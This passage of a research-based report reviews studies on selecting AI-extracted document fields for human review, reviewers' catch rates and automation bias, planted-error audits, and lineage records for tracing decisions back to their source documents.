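Jin and colleagues, at the bank OCBC, also set an error limit. Their software accepts a field when its combined score reaches a threshold, which the software chooses with a statistical test on labelled fields not used in training. When two extraction models disagree, the software keeps the value with the higher score. The table shows coverage at three error limits. The column on stated confidence gives the range of coverage for the two models when the software used only their own confidence.

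| Documents | Fields right before selection | Coverage with stated confidence, 10% limit | Combined score, 5% limit | Combined score, 10% limit | Combined score, 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 52–54% | 0.1–1.6% | 28.1% | 49.4% | 66.5% |
| Synthetic invoices | 60–64% | 0.1–7.0% | 68.4% | 72.3% | 81.6% |
| Advertising order forms | 63–64% | 0.1–2.9% | 41.3% | 70.8% | 83.8% |

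These coverage figures are far higher than Gurram's, although the models were right only slightly more often. The combined score includes page layout signals that Gurram's score lacks, and the second model sometimes supplies the right value when the first is wrong. The comparison is still uneven because Jin and colleagues' guarantee is closest to Gurram's certificate for independent fields. They report no correction for clustering, so their threshold may exceed its limit more often than they intend.

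The synthetic invoices also show a weakness of any limit on the average error rate. If the gate used its full error allowance, raising the limit from 5% to 10% to 20% increased the correct accepted values only from 65.0% to 65.1% to 65.3% of all fields. Almost every field that the looser limits added was wrong, because the score ranked the values so well that the gate had already accepted nearly all the correct ones at 5%.

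The cost rule avoids this problem because it applies to each field separately. A 10% limit is also very loose for an important field. If the agency accepted gross pay figures with a 10% error rate, each would carry an expected loss of 40 dollars, while a review costs 2 dollars. Jin and colleagues themselves describe a single wrongly approved value as a critical financial and compliance error.

### When reviewer time is limited

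The cost rule assumes that the agency can review every field that deserves it. If it cannot, reviewers should start with the fields where a minute of work prevents the largest expected loss,

(1 − p) × d × L / minutes per review.

If reviewers catch every error and each review takes the same time, they should check the fields with the highest expected loss first. A gross pay figure with p = 0.97 has an expected loss of 12 dollars. For a household size with p = 0.99, the expected loss is about 4.60 dollars, since half of its errors cause a denial that costs 915 dollars. For a telephone number with p = 0.50, it is 2 dollars, so the telephone number comes last even though it has the lowest confidence.

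*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, a November 2026 simulation by Alex Chohlas-Wood of New York University, compares ways to spend limited review time on food-assistance cases. A state's payment error rate is its overpayments plus underpayments as a share of the benefits it issues. From October 2027, states with a rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefits themselves, starting at 5%. Many agencies therefore want experienced staff to check cases before benefits are paid.

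The study used the results of the quality-control reviews that the federal government requires, which record the errors found in a sample of cases and their causes. A statistical model, trained on the 2022 and 2023 records, predicted which 2024 cases contained an error. Chohlas-Wood then simulated three strategies:

- **Risk-based review:** Staff check the cases with the highest predicted risk and search one or more categories, such as earned income or housing costs, for errors.
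- **AI-based review:** A language model compares the case documents with the record and flags specific discrepancies, and staff check the flags, starting with the categories where errors have cost the most.
- **Combined review:** Staff check all the AI flags, starting with the highest-risk cases, and then search the cases without flags in the same order.

The simulation used errors from the records and, instead of running a language model, assumed that one would flag 80% of the errors visible in the case documents and that 80% of its flags would be real errors. It also assumed that staff would take five minutes to check each flag and would correct 80% of the real errors they checked. An ordinary search of one category took ten minutes and had a 50% chance of correcting the errors there. Labour cost the state $30 an hour after federal reimbursement, so checking a flag cost $2.50 and searching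 a category cost $5.

Under these assumptions, checking flags takes about eight minutes per corrected error on average, because 64% of checks lead to a correction. An ordinary search takes 100 minutes per correction if one category in five contains an error.

Of the 49 jurisdictions in the study, 27 started at or above the 6% threshold. Combined review brought 26 of them below it, risk-based review 25, and AI-based review 19. Combined review cost less than risk-based review in 22 of the 25 jurisdictions that both methods brought below the threshold. The median cost of risk-based review was about seven times that of combined review.

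Flags alone were not enough in some states, because a model cannot flag income that is missing from the case file. In California, flags quickly brought the error rate below 6%, and risk-based review needed about ten times as much staff time. In Massachusetts, reviewers ran out of flags before the error rate reached 6%.

The results also support ranking by expected loss rather than by the chance of an error. In five states, including Nevada and Alabama, AI-based review could be cheaper than combined review because staff started with the categories where errors had cost the most. The risk model predicts whether a case contains an error above 56 dollars, but not how large the error is.

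Knowing where in a case an error might be helped reviewers more than knowing which cases had errors. Even when the simulation gave staff a perfect list of the cases with errors, risk-based review cost three times as much as combined review, because staff had to search each case. Confidence scores for each field could likewise help reviewers more than a single score for the whole document, by showing them where to look.

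The factor of seven is much less certain than the direction of the result. It fell to 4.2 when a flag took ten minutes to check, to 3.5 when an ordinary search took five minutes, and to 2.8 when such a search succeeded 80% of the time. The study cites a state where experienced staff checked earned and unearned income together in under five minutes per case, compared with ten minutes per category in the main simulation, but a quicker search may find fewer errors.

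The costs exclude developing the AI system and the time staff spend correcting errors. The public records show lower error rates than the official figures, which makes the 6% threshold easier to reach in the simulation. The simulation does not measure wrong denials or delays for applicants. Nobody has yet shown that a language model can find 80% of the visible errors in real case files.

The combined strategy fell short only in the District of Columbia, which needed to eliminate about 57% of its error dollars. It eliminated 55%, because staff never searched flagged cases for other errors, the simulated model missed some errors, and cases without a risk score got no review. When staff also searched the unflagged categories of flagged cases and worked in order of risk throughout, all 27 jurisdictions fell below 6%, but most needed more review time.

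The combined strategy depends more on the reviewers than on the flags, because flagged cases get no further search, while unflagged cases can still get an ordinary one. When the simulated model flagged only 60% of visible errors instead of 80%, combined review still brought 25 jurisdictions below 6%. When reviewers corrected only 60% of the real errors flagged, the number fell to 24.

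## Whether reviewers catch the errors that reach them

Sending a doubtful field to a person removes an error only if the person notices it. Lonkar argues that an organisation should measure how often reviewers notice errors instead of treating the presence of a reviewer as evidence of safety. He distinguishes four results of a review: the reviewer corrects a wrong value, accepts a wrong value, needlessly changes a correct value, or passes an unclear case to someone else. The catch rate compares only the first two, but needless changes matter too, because each one can put a new error in the record.

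Reviewers catch fewer errors when they accept a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. Some people do the opposite and stop trusting a system after seeing it make a mistake, even if it makes fewer mistakes than people do. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reviews research that found both tendencies and reports the closest available test of field review.

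### An experiment with emission figures

Beck and colleagues paid 2,784 people in the United States, recruited through the crowdwork site Prolific, to check greenhouse-gas figures from company reports. Each screen showed a table from a report and one figure from an AI system, such as 533 tonnes for a company's Scope 3 emissions in 2020. Scope 1 covers emissions from a company's own operations, Scope 2 those from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 those from the rest of its supply chain. Participants marked each figure as correct or incorrect. Every screen also listed the rules for a correct figure, such as that it must cover the whole company.

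The researchers wrote the figures by hand and modelled the wrong ones on errors that language models had made on similar tables. Everyone saw the same ten tables. The researchers used the first three to influence participants' expectations and scored only the other seven. Four of those seven came with a wrong figure and three with a correct one.

They varied three conditions at random, which gave eight groups:

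- Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, and the other half only had to reject it.
- The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half of the participants could win a bonus of 0.75 pounds if they were among the most accurate 10%. The basic pay was 1.95 pounds.

Participants judged 68% of the figures correctly when they had to supply a replacement and 66% when they did not. Someone who rejected every figure without looking at the tables would have scored 57%, so reading the tables added only about ten points.

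Participants caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or scope, but only 31% of errors they had to apply one of the stated rules to catch. The strongest systems in ExtractBench Pro also had more trouble with interpretation than with reading, so reviewers may be weakest at finding the errors that good models still make.

The paper shows the overall rates of missed and needless corrections only in a chart, but its other figures allow an estimate. If the four wrong figures included one wrong digit, one wrong year, one wrong scope and one broken rule, the catch rate was

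(82 + 77 + 77 + 31) / 4 = 67%,

and participants missed about a third of the errors. For overall accuracy to be 67% as well, they must also have rejected about a third of the correct figures. One table accounts for most of those needless rejections. It came from a BlackBerry report, and judging it required knowing the difference between two ways of calculating Scope 2 emissions. Only 21% of participants accepted the correct figure. On the other two tables with correct figures, the rate of needless rejections works out at about 10%.

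### Effort, attitudes and bonuses

Participants who had to type in a replacement rejected fewer figures, so they accepted more wrong ones but also more correct ones. Beck and colleagues attribute the drop to effort. Rejecting a figure adds work, and people learn to avoid it. Survey researchers have similarly found that respondents report less when a "yes" leads to more questions.

Effort explains the missed errors better than it explains the fall in needless rejections. Participants had to find a replacement before they could type it, and someone who searched the table and arrived at the suggested figure again would probably accept it. The two effects roughly cancelled out in overall accuracy, which was two points higher with the extra work in the simple comparison but no different after the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

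Many review screens have the same imbalance, because a reviewer can confirm a value with one key but has to look up and type a correction. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether each value is right and another group correct the rejected ones. Rejecting a value would then take no more effort than accepting it.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Of the 3,187 people who answered six questions about AI and automation, 1,230 checked the figures a week later. The more sceptical half rejected more of both the wrong and the correct figures, but were more accurate overall. People who liked AI missed more errors, probably because people who trust the source of a figure compare it less carefully with the table.

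The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may also differ in other ways, such as being more careful. Suspicion also helped on this test because more than half of the scored figures were wrong. If only 8% of the values in a queue are wrong, a suspicious reviewer could change many more correct values by mistake. The participants who had not answered the survey performed like those who favoured AI, so an agency should not assume that its reviewers will be sceptical.

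The bonus had no consistent effect. It was small, and only one person in ten could win it. Beck and colleagues also suspect that the participants were already trying hard and that the tables were difficult. Nor does a bonus help a reviewer who misunderstands the rule. Participants whose first three figures were all wrong were not noticeably more careful afterwards.

The study's participants were crowdworkers without training in emissions accounting, and ten tables are too few for boredom or fatigue to build up as they might over a day of casework. No group did the task without suggestions, so it is unclear from the study whether the suggested figures misled participants or whether participants would have made as many mistakes alone. The results are also a poor guide to a queue where most values are correct, because a high share of the suggested figures were wrong.

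### Checking by eye and typing again

Organisations already had to catch errors when people typed all the data. In visual checking, a person compares the entered values with the original document, which is also how most review screens work. In double entry, someone types the values twice, software lists the differences, and a person resolves them by checking the document.

Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to enter 30 data sheets each, using double entry, visual checking or single entry without a check. Visual checking left about 31 times as many errors as double entry (2,958% more) and was not significantly better than no check. Because of the remaining errors, two-thirds of the students who checked by eye got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a measure of how consistently a set of questions measures one thing. Some values were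 wrong by more than 0.40.

The gap was smaller in *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2015), a conference poster on a study in which students checked 20 data sheets. Visual checking left 2.4 times as many errors as double entry, and reading the data aloud with a partner left 4.7 times as many. Double entry took 45% longer than visual checking.

The ratios of 31 and 2.4 are hard to compare because if double entry leaves almost no errors, even a few errors from another method produce a huge ratio. Both studies still rank double entry first. Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) also rank it first in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, and add that people who settle mismatches should compare the values with the original sheet, not just make the two entries agree.

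An agency could use the same method to check a model. The caseworker would see only the pay stub and an empty box, not the model's gross pay figure of 1,750 dollars to confirm. If the caseworker typed 1,150, the software would report the difference. Hiding the model's figure keeps the caseworker from accepting it out of habit. The extra time would be easiest to justify for the few fields that determine the benefit.

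This evidence comes from students who worked with data sheets, not from caseworkers who review extracted documents. Retyping a value also does not catch errors of interpretation. If the caseworker and the model both mistake net pay for gross pay, their entries will match.

### Court reviewers with quoted evidence

If a person who is sued for a debt does not respond, the court can rule for the creditor in a default judgment. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County sends its staff as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year. Its attorneys spend about four minutes on each, although a file averages 55 pages and the law sets more than a dozen requirements.

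Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the creditor. In 4%, a defect should have prevented the judgment, and in 10%, inconsistencies should have reduced the amount. The court had also rejected none of 92 cases sampled from the requests, although six had a severe defect. These defects were in the creditors' papers, not in extracted data, but the result suggests that a rushed review of a long file can achieve little.

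The researchers then built an assistant for this review. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picks out passages relevant to a requirement, software confirms that each passage appears in the file, and the model recommends whether the requirement is satisfied. The reviewer sees the recommendation with the quoted passages and can open the original page.

The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. With the assistant, average accuracy per requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points, and time per requirement fell by 25.9%.

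The largest gain was on the charge-off balance, the amount the borrower owed when the original lender wrote off the debt. Errors on this requirement fell by 62%. The counts behind that figure, which can be reconstructed from the paper's rates, come from 204 reviews in each group.

| Charge-off balance | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defects caught, out of 14 | 11 | 12 |
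| Defects missed | 3 | 2 |
| Valid cases wrongly rejected | 26 | 9 |
| All errors | 29 | 11 |

Of the 18 errors avoided, 17 were wrongful rejections and only one was a missed defect. The assistant mainly helped students find evidence that was in the file, so they rejected fewer valid cases for lacking it. That is a benefit, but the 62% is little help in estimating how many wrong values a reviewer would miss.

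Across all seven requirements, students without the assistant caught 67 of 89 defects, or 75%, and students with it caught 75, or 84%. Six of the eight additional catches came from the requirement that the creditor not ask for more than the original complaint did. The assisted students caught one fewer defect on the borrower's address.

The students corrected most of the assistant's wrong recommendations, but they accepted some wrong ones on points that unassisted students had judged correctly. On the requirement about the amount requested, the assistant alone was right in 93% of cases and the students who used it were right in 91%, so they sometimes overruled it wrongly.

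The students also had better conditions than the court's staff, with a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, but they were new to the work. The software marked any requirement a student had not reached as satisfied, so running out of time counted as acceptance.

### Funding claims in Portugal

*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that government reviewers used on real applications. Portuguese homeowners submitted about 80,000 applications for money towards energy-saving improvements, averaging 11 documents each. GPT-4o extracts values from the invoices and certificates, and software compares them with what the applicant entered. The software marks matching values as needing no verification and sends mismatches to a reviewer.

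The researchers checked about 7,000 fields from 200 applications. The output was accurate for 88% of them, and reviewers could skip the manual check for about 76%. Reviewers' productivity rose by about 20%. The researchers did not measure how many errors the reviewers caught out of those that reached them.

Marques and colleagues offer indirect evidence. The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4% after the system came into use, which they take as a sign that reviewers made fewer mistakes. That is possible, but other things may have changed between the two periods. Appeals also reveal few overpayments, because applicants have little reason to contest them.

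Some reviewers lost confidence in the tool after seeing it make errors, although these were typically minor mistakes or false alarms. Marques and colleagues warn that such reviewers may stop using the tool. If they do, even its correct warnings won't help them catch errors.

A second programme, which supports companies that want to expand abroad, provides a possible sign of automation bias. GPT-4o drafted a summary of each application for the reviewers. On 50 earlier applications that people had summarised without AI, the similarity between their summaries and the model's was 0.77, where 1 means identical. On 11 applications where reviewers had the tool, it was 0.99, and measures of shared wording rose from below 0.35 to above 0.9. Marques and colleagues present this as better alignment and more standard evaluations, but the scores would look the same if reviewers had passed on the model's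 drafts almost unread.

### What the reviewer can compare

The findings differ partly because reviewers saw different things and looked for different mistakes. The table compares the conditions and gives a catch rate for all but one, for which none is available.

| What the reviewer sees | Study | Errors or defects caught |
|---|---|---|
| One value beside its source table | Beck and colleagues | About 67%, from 31% to 82% by type of error |
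| The whole file and a checklist | Worledge and colleagues | 75% |
| The file, a recommendation and quoted passages | Worledge and colleagues | 84% |
| Only the final decision | None | Unknown |

None of these studies tests whether people catch a field error that has already spread into a decision. The court study comes closest, because the students judged a recommendation that depended on extracted passages. But they also had the whole file, and the researchers did not plant extraction errors and follow them into the recommendation. Singh and Pawar's experiment on how errors spread, described earlier, did plant errors, but it used a language model and a program, not people, to look for them. An agency that asks staff to review finished decisions therefore has no measured catch rate to rely on.

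There are reasons to expect reviewers to catch few of the errors that reach them. In the benefits case, a reviewer who sees the misread gross pay next to the pay stub only has to compare two numbers, but one who sees only that the household's income is over the limit must either trust the decision or redo the case.

Other research supports showing people the source. Worledge and colleagues cite findings that free-form explanations from an AI system make people more likely to accept its wrong recommendations, while evidence they can check reduces this effect. They also describe an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues (2024) with 206 law students. When an AI system highlighted passages in legal complaints, the students finished 30% faster without a measurable loss of quality. AI summaries alone did not improve their speed or the quality of their work.

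Showing evidence beside a value can also give reviewers false confidence. The research tool in Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *ReviewPilot*, marks an extracted value as "verified" when software finds the quoted excerpt in the PDF. This check confirms that the excerpt is there, but not that it supports the value. A reviewer who takes the label literally may not compare the two, and so may miss, for example, that the gross pay field contains net pay.

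The clearest example of people following a wrong AI answer comes from management consulting. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues deliberately chose a task that looked ordinary but that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants who worked without AI were right 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those who had GPT-4 and 60.0% for those who had also received an overview of how to prompt it. Both groups with GPT-4 were faster. The mistakes concerned a whole analysis rather than a single field, but they show that skilled people can accept a wrong conclusion they would probably have avoided alone.

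### How expected accuracy affects checking

A reviewer also has to decide how long to look. Lijo models this decision for someone who checks a draft that contains an error with probability q. If there is an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ),

where κ is the average time it takes to find one. Each extra minute therefore finds less than the one before. Repairing an error costs R minutes, and a missed error costs c minutes later. The reviewer chooses V to minimise the expected total time:

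V + q × [(1 − e^(−V/κ)) × R + e^(−V/κ) × c].

At the best V, the chance of missing an existing error is κ / (q(c − R)). Multiplying this by the error rate q gives the share of all drafts that go out with an error, κ / (c − R), which does not depend on q.

Lijo illustrates this with κ = 5 minutes, R = 10 minutes and c = 600 minutes. With these values, 5/590, or 0.85%, of all drafts go out with an error, whether 10% or 1% of them contained one before review. The reviewer should check each draft for about 12 minutes in the first case and less than a minute in the second. In this model, a more accurate system saves the reviewer time but does not make the final output more accurate until its error rate falls below 0.85%, at which point checking takes more time than it saves.

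When a reviewer overestimates the system's accuracy, the organisation can lose more time to missed errors than the reviewer saves by checking less. Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error but the reviewer believes that 1% do. The reviewer checks for less than a minute instead of 12, and 8.5% of drafts go out wrong, ten times as many as with 12 minutes of checking. The reviewer appears about 12 minutes faster per draft, but the organisation loses about 33 minutes per draft once it has dealt with the extra errors. The exact numbers depend on the assumed formula for finding errors. In Lijo's simulations with other formulas, reviewers who expected too few errors were still at least as fast and let through at least as many errors.

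Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short briefs, each with nine financial figures from the quarterly reports of three companies. In some briefs, a program had replaced one figure with a wrong one, such as a figure from another period. Claude could look up any figure in the reports. Its prompt valued each look-up at three minutes and each error that reached the client at ten hours, and stated how often the briefs contained errors.

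In one test, 30% of the drafts contained an error. When the prompt gave the true error rate, no wrong figures remained in the 40 briefs. When the prompt gave a rate of 3%, the model checked about seven fewer of the nine figures, and a wrong figure remained in 22.5% of the briefs, or roughly three out of four of those whose drafts contained an error.

The model missed wrong figures because it did not look up the lines that would have exposed them. Whenever it did look up such a line, it corrected the figure. Checking all nine figures takes 27 minutes, which is worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. The stated rate was 3%, so the model correctly calculated that checking was not worthwhile, but the stated rate was false. Adding an instruction to treat the rate as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model noted that the rate was unverified and then checked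 nothing.

The experiment tested only one model, so it is not direct evidence about people. Beck and colleagues' result is a reason for caution in applying the finding to human reviewers, since seeing three correct or three wrong figures at the start did not change how their participants checked the rest. However, those participants saw examples and never read a stated error rate.

Reviewers may also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Lijo refers to the low-prevalence effect, which Wolfe and colleagues described in 2005, in which people searching for a target miss it more often when it seldom appears. None of the reviewer studies above varied the share of errors to test this on documents. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong in the emissions experiment, compared with about 6% of the requirements in the court study. The law students still caught at least as large a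 share of the errors, but their task, training and time were so different that the comparison cannot show whether the effect applies. If it does apply to field review, an agency's reviewers could catch a smaller share of errors as its extraction model improves.

### Counting the errors that escape

An escaped error is a wrong value that is still in the record after all checks and reviews. Suppose an agency extracts 10,000 fields and 200 of them are wrong. It sends 1,500 fields to reviewers, including 120 of the wrong ones. If the reviewers catch 70%, they correct 84 errors and miss 36. The other 80 errors never reach a person, so

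80 + 36 = 116

errors escape. The table shows how this number changes with one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Errors never reviewed | Errors missed in review | Correct values made wrong | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 80 | 36 | 0 | 116 |
| Reviewers catch 90% | 80 | 12 | 0 | 92 |
| 160 wrong values reach reviewers | 40 | 48 | 0 | 88 |
| Reviewers spoil 2% of correct values | 80 | 36 | 28 | 144 |
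| Reviewers spoil 10% of correct values | 80 | 36 | 138 | 254 |

Even perfect reviewers would leave 80 errors in the starting case, so an agency cannot get below 80 by training its reviewers. It has to send them more of the wrong values, which requires a better confidence score or a larger review queue.

In the last row, review leaves the data worse than no review would. The queue contains 1,380 correct values, and spoiling a tenth of them adds 138 errors, while the reviewers fix only 84. Review improves the data only if reviewers spoil fewer than about 6% of the correct values they see. Participants rejected an estimated 10% of the correct figures in the two easier emission tables, but the share spoiled would be lower, because some reviewers who reject a correct value will discover their mistake when they look for a replacement.

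A catch rate of 70% is close to the estimates for the emission figures and the unassisted law students. The SNAP simulation in the previous section assumed 80%. Gosmar and Zenezini's invoice pipeline gives some support for that rate, since human corrections fixed four-fifths of its faulty documents. But 80% looks too optimistic for errors that require a reviewer to apply a rule, given the 31% in the emissions experiment.

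An agency could also mislead its reviewers unintentionally by telling them that the system is 98% accurate. In this count, 2% of all fields are wrong, but 8% of those in the queue are, because the threshold selects doubtful values. Reviewers who relied on the 98% figure would expect only a quarter of the errors in the queue, and in Lijo's model, that belief leads to less checking.

### Legal duties and planted errors

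Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*). The rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

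*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still difficult to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise their own automation bias. The share of errors that reviewers catch would be one concrete piece of evidence, but an agency cannot calculate it from ordinary review records, because those records don't include the errors that reviewers missed.

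An agency can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by using planted errors, also called seeded errors. It changes some values in records that staff have already confirmed as correct, mixes these records into the normal queue, and counts how many of the changed values the reviewers correct. It can also include unchanged records from the same confirmed set to measure how often reviewers replace correct values with wrong ones. Software must restore the original values before any decision, so that planted errors the reviewers miss do not harm applicants.

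In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, researchers planted errors in 20 data sheets and asked 412 undergraduates to find and correct them. Beck and colleagues used the same method with the emission figures, and Lijo used it with the financial briefs.

A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If reviewers catch 35 out of 50, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 81%. At that range, reviewers would miss between 23 and 53 of the 120 wrong values in the invented queue, and between 103 and 133 errors would escape in total. With 200 planted errors and the same catch rate, the interval narrows to between 63% and 76%.

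The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. An agency that plants only wrong digits might measure a catch rate of 82%, as in the emissions experiment, while its reviewers catch only 31% of the errors that involve a rule. Lijo warns that planted errors can overstate detection. In his own test, the AI reviewer caught 89% of the wrong figures copied from another company in the same brief, which made the figure appear twice, but between 44% and 67% of the other kinds of error. It is safest to plant errors that the agency's own extraction model has made, in the proportions in which it makes them.

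Planting errors to test reviewers can change how they review. Adding 50 errors to the invented queue raises the share of wrong values from 8% to about 11%, and reviewers who know about the test may check more carefully. Spreading the planted errors over several weeks would disturb the work less than adding them in one large batch, but the test would take longer.

The method covers only the fields reviewers see. To estimate the 80 errors that bypass them, the agency has to draw a random sample of the accepted fields and have someone check each value against its document, preferably by retyping it without seeing the model's answer.

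## Tracing a decision back to the field and the source document

When an applicant appeals, or a check reveals a wrong value, the agency has to find out what the decision was based on. It can do so only if its software recorded, at the time of the decision, which fields were used and which document each value came from. Such a record is called lineage. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of these records for language models, uses "lineage" only for how data changed over time and "provenance" for where it came from, and an agency hearing an appeal needs to know both.

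Lonkar lists what an organisation should store for each extracted value, but he has not tested this design. The table applies his list to the invented benefits case and adds the rules that used the value. In this case, the pay stub said "Bi-weekly" but the software returned "weekly", which led to a denial.

| What to store | Pay frequency in the benefits case |
|---|---|
| Document version | Pay stub, second upload, with a hash (a number computed from the file that changes if the file changes) |
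| Position | Page 1, a rectangle around the pay period line |
| Raw text | "weekly" |
| Normalised value | Weekly, 52 pay periods a year |
| Extraction version | Version 12, a number that covers the model, prompt, schema and OCR software |
| Confidence | 0.97 |
| Checks | Passed type and range; no previous stub for comparison |
| Reviewer action | None, because the score was above the threshold |
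| Later use | Income rule, then income limit rule, then the denial on 2 April |

The raw text and the normalised value need separate entries because they reveal different mistakes. Here the raw text differs from the printed words, so the software misread the page. If the raw text were "Bi-weekly" and the normalised value "twice a month", the software would have read the page correctly but misinterpreted an ambiguous word. Lonkar also wants separate states for missing, illegible, ambiguous and not applicable values, since an empty cell could mean any of these.

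A new prompt or OCR program can introduce an error even when the model stays the same, so Lonkar would assign a new version number after any change to the processing chain. The agency also has to keep the source file. With only the hash, it can confirm that a file produced later is the original, but it cannot recover what was on the page.

### Backward and forward queries

A backward query starts from a decision and finds what it was based on. For the denied applicant, it works like this:

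1. The denial came from the income limit rule, which compared a monthly income of 4,983.33 dollars with a limit of 2,600.
2. The limit came from a household size of 3, and the income came from a gross pay of 1,150 dollars and a weekly pay frequency.
3. Each of these three values has a stored position in a document, so the software can show a caseworker three small images of the page beside the three values.

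The caseworker sees "Bi-weekly" next to "weekly" and finds the error after checking three of the 12 fields. Without the stored links, the caseworker would have to redo the whole case to learn which field was wrong, and still wouldn't know whether the software or a colleague had entered the wrong value.

A forward query starts from a fault and finds the decisions it may have affected. Suppose the agency learns that version 12 drops "Bi-" when a line breaks at the hyphen. Version 12 read 4,000 pay stubs and returned "weekly" for 600 of them, and only those 600 can contain this error. Staff check these in five hours, at 30 seconds per image, and find 150 that should be every two weeks. The agency reruns its rules on these 150 cases with the right value. In 70 cases a denial becomes an approval, in 60 the monthly payment rises, and in 20 the household is still over the limit.

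Many of the 130 affected households might never have appealed. But the forward query works only if the software keeps old values. If a caseworker's correction overwrites "weekly", the agency can no longer find the decisions that used that value.

### What existing standards record

Databases have long had lineage, which means information about which input rows contributed to each output row. *TrajectoryDB* (2026), a paper about storing the records of AI agents, summarises this research. One system, Titian, saves these links while a large job runs. Another, GProM, saves nothing and rewrites the query to work out the links when someone asks, so the original job needs less computation but answering the later question needs more.

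GProM's approach suits the agency's rules, which return the same result each time, but not extraction, because a language model may return a different value on a second run. The agency therefore has to save each value's location on the page during extraction. Database lineage alone can trace the denial to the row that holds the application, but no further, because that row came from an image, which has no rows to link to.

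OpenLineage, an open standard for data pipelines, records each run of a job and the datasets it read and wrote. Its column-level lineage also lists the input columns used to compute each output column. For the agency, this would show that the decision column depends on the pay frequency column. That helps an engineer who wants to change the column, but the dependency is the same for every application the agency has processed. It therefore doesn't identify the 600 records from version 12 or the line on one applicant's stub. An organisation can add its own entries to the standard, but it has to design the link from a value to a page itself.

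PROV, published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) in 2013, is more general. It uses three kinds of object. An entity is a piece of data, such as the pay stub, the extracted value or the denial. An activity is a process, such as extraction or the application of a rule. An agent is a person, organisation or program responsible for an activity. Relations connect these objects. For example, the extraction used the stub and generated the value, and the rule used the value and generated the denial. Following these relations from the denial back to the stub answers the backward query, and following them the other way answers the forward query. PROV can represent one value on one page, but only if the organisation chooses to make each value an entity and store its position, which the standard doesn't require.

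*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to AI agents. It represents the prompt, the model and its settings, each call to the model, and the response as separate objects. A programmer marks a function in the code, and the software then saves its inputs and outputs each time it runs. The paper demonstrates this on a metal 3D printer. After each printed layer, GPT-4o uses scores from a physics model to choose how to continue. Each choice feeds into the next, so one bad answer can affect the rest of the print. Users can query the saved record to find where wrong data originated and which later steps it reached.

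The researchers demonstrated this on one workflow and had not finished the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation. They did not measure how often the record led to the true cause of an error. Their software so far saves only an agent's name and identifier, although the design has room for the versions of the agent's tools. The agency's forward query would fail without those versions.

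If one model call reads a pay stub and returns 12 values, the record links the whole stub to the whole response. More recording of this kind would not show which part of the stub each value came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this research, concludes that PROV, OpenLineage and similar standards are useful building blocks but do not solve the problem for agents. Few existing formats cover an agent's retrieved documents, tool results, memory, intermediate claims and final actions in one record.

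### How reliable evidence links are

The link from a value to its place on the page usually comes from a model, so it can be wrong too. ExtractBench Pro, the test of deliberately hard documents, scored these links for 18 systems. Its grounding F1 score counts a value only if the value and the cited location are right.

| System | Value F1 | Grounding F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 96.3 | 72.2 |
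| LlamaExtract, highest setting | 92.7 | 66.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 93.1 | 60.3 |
| Datalab | 82.5 | 46.5 |
| Pulse | 72.1 | 19.2 |
| LlamaExtract, cheapest setting | 47.2 | 49.4 |

Astra had the best grounding score of all 18. The gap between the columns is only a rough measure of bad links, because the two scores cannot cover exactly the same values. If they did, the cheapest LlamaExtract setting could not have scored higher on the second measure than on the first. The scores probably cover different values because the benchmark has location labels for 81 of its 100 documents.

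Zhang and colleagues found that the coding agents tend to cite labels that appear literally in the document and to leave out the sources of values they calculated. A full citation for the weekly total of 254 audience points, for example, would include the definition of the total on page 2 of the report, the programmes' points on page 7, the sub-channels on page 8 and the limits on page 9. The number 254 may not appear on any of these pages. An auditor with a link to page 7 alone could not discover that the system had ignored a limit on page 9.

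A link can also correctly show where a value came from when the value itself is wrong. In the amended shareholding report described earlier, a reviewer who follows the link for the outdated figure will find that figure on page 5. Complete evidence for the correct figure would include the last table on page 32, the note on page 2 and the ticked box on page 30.

Harikrishnan and colleagues measured location errors separately from value errors. On familiar kinds of document, their small location model marked the right place for 42.1% of fields before extra training and 85.2% after it. On two new kinds of form, the trained model reached only 69.9% and 58.6%. Agencies that receive a new form should therefore expect less accurate links to the source document, even if the extracted values are as accurate as before.

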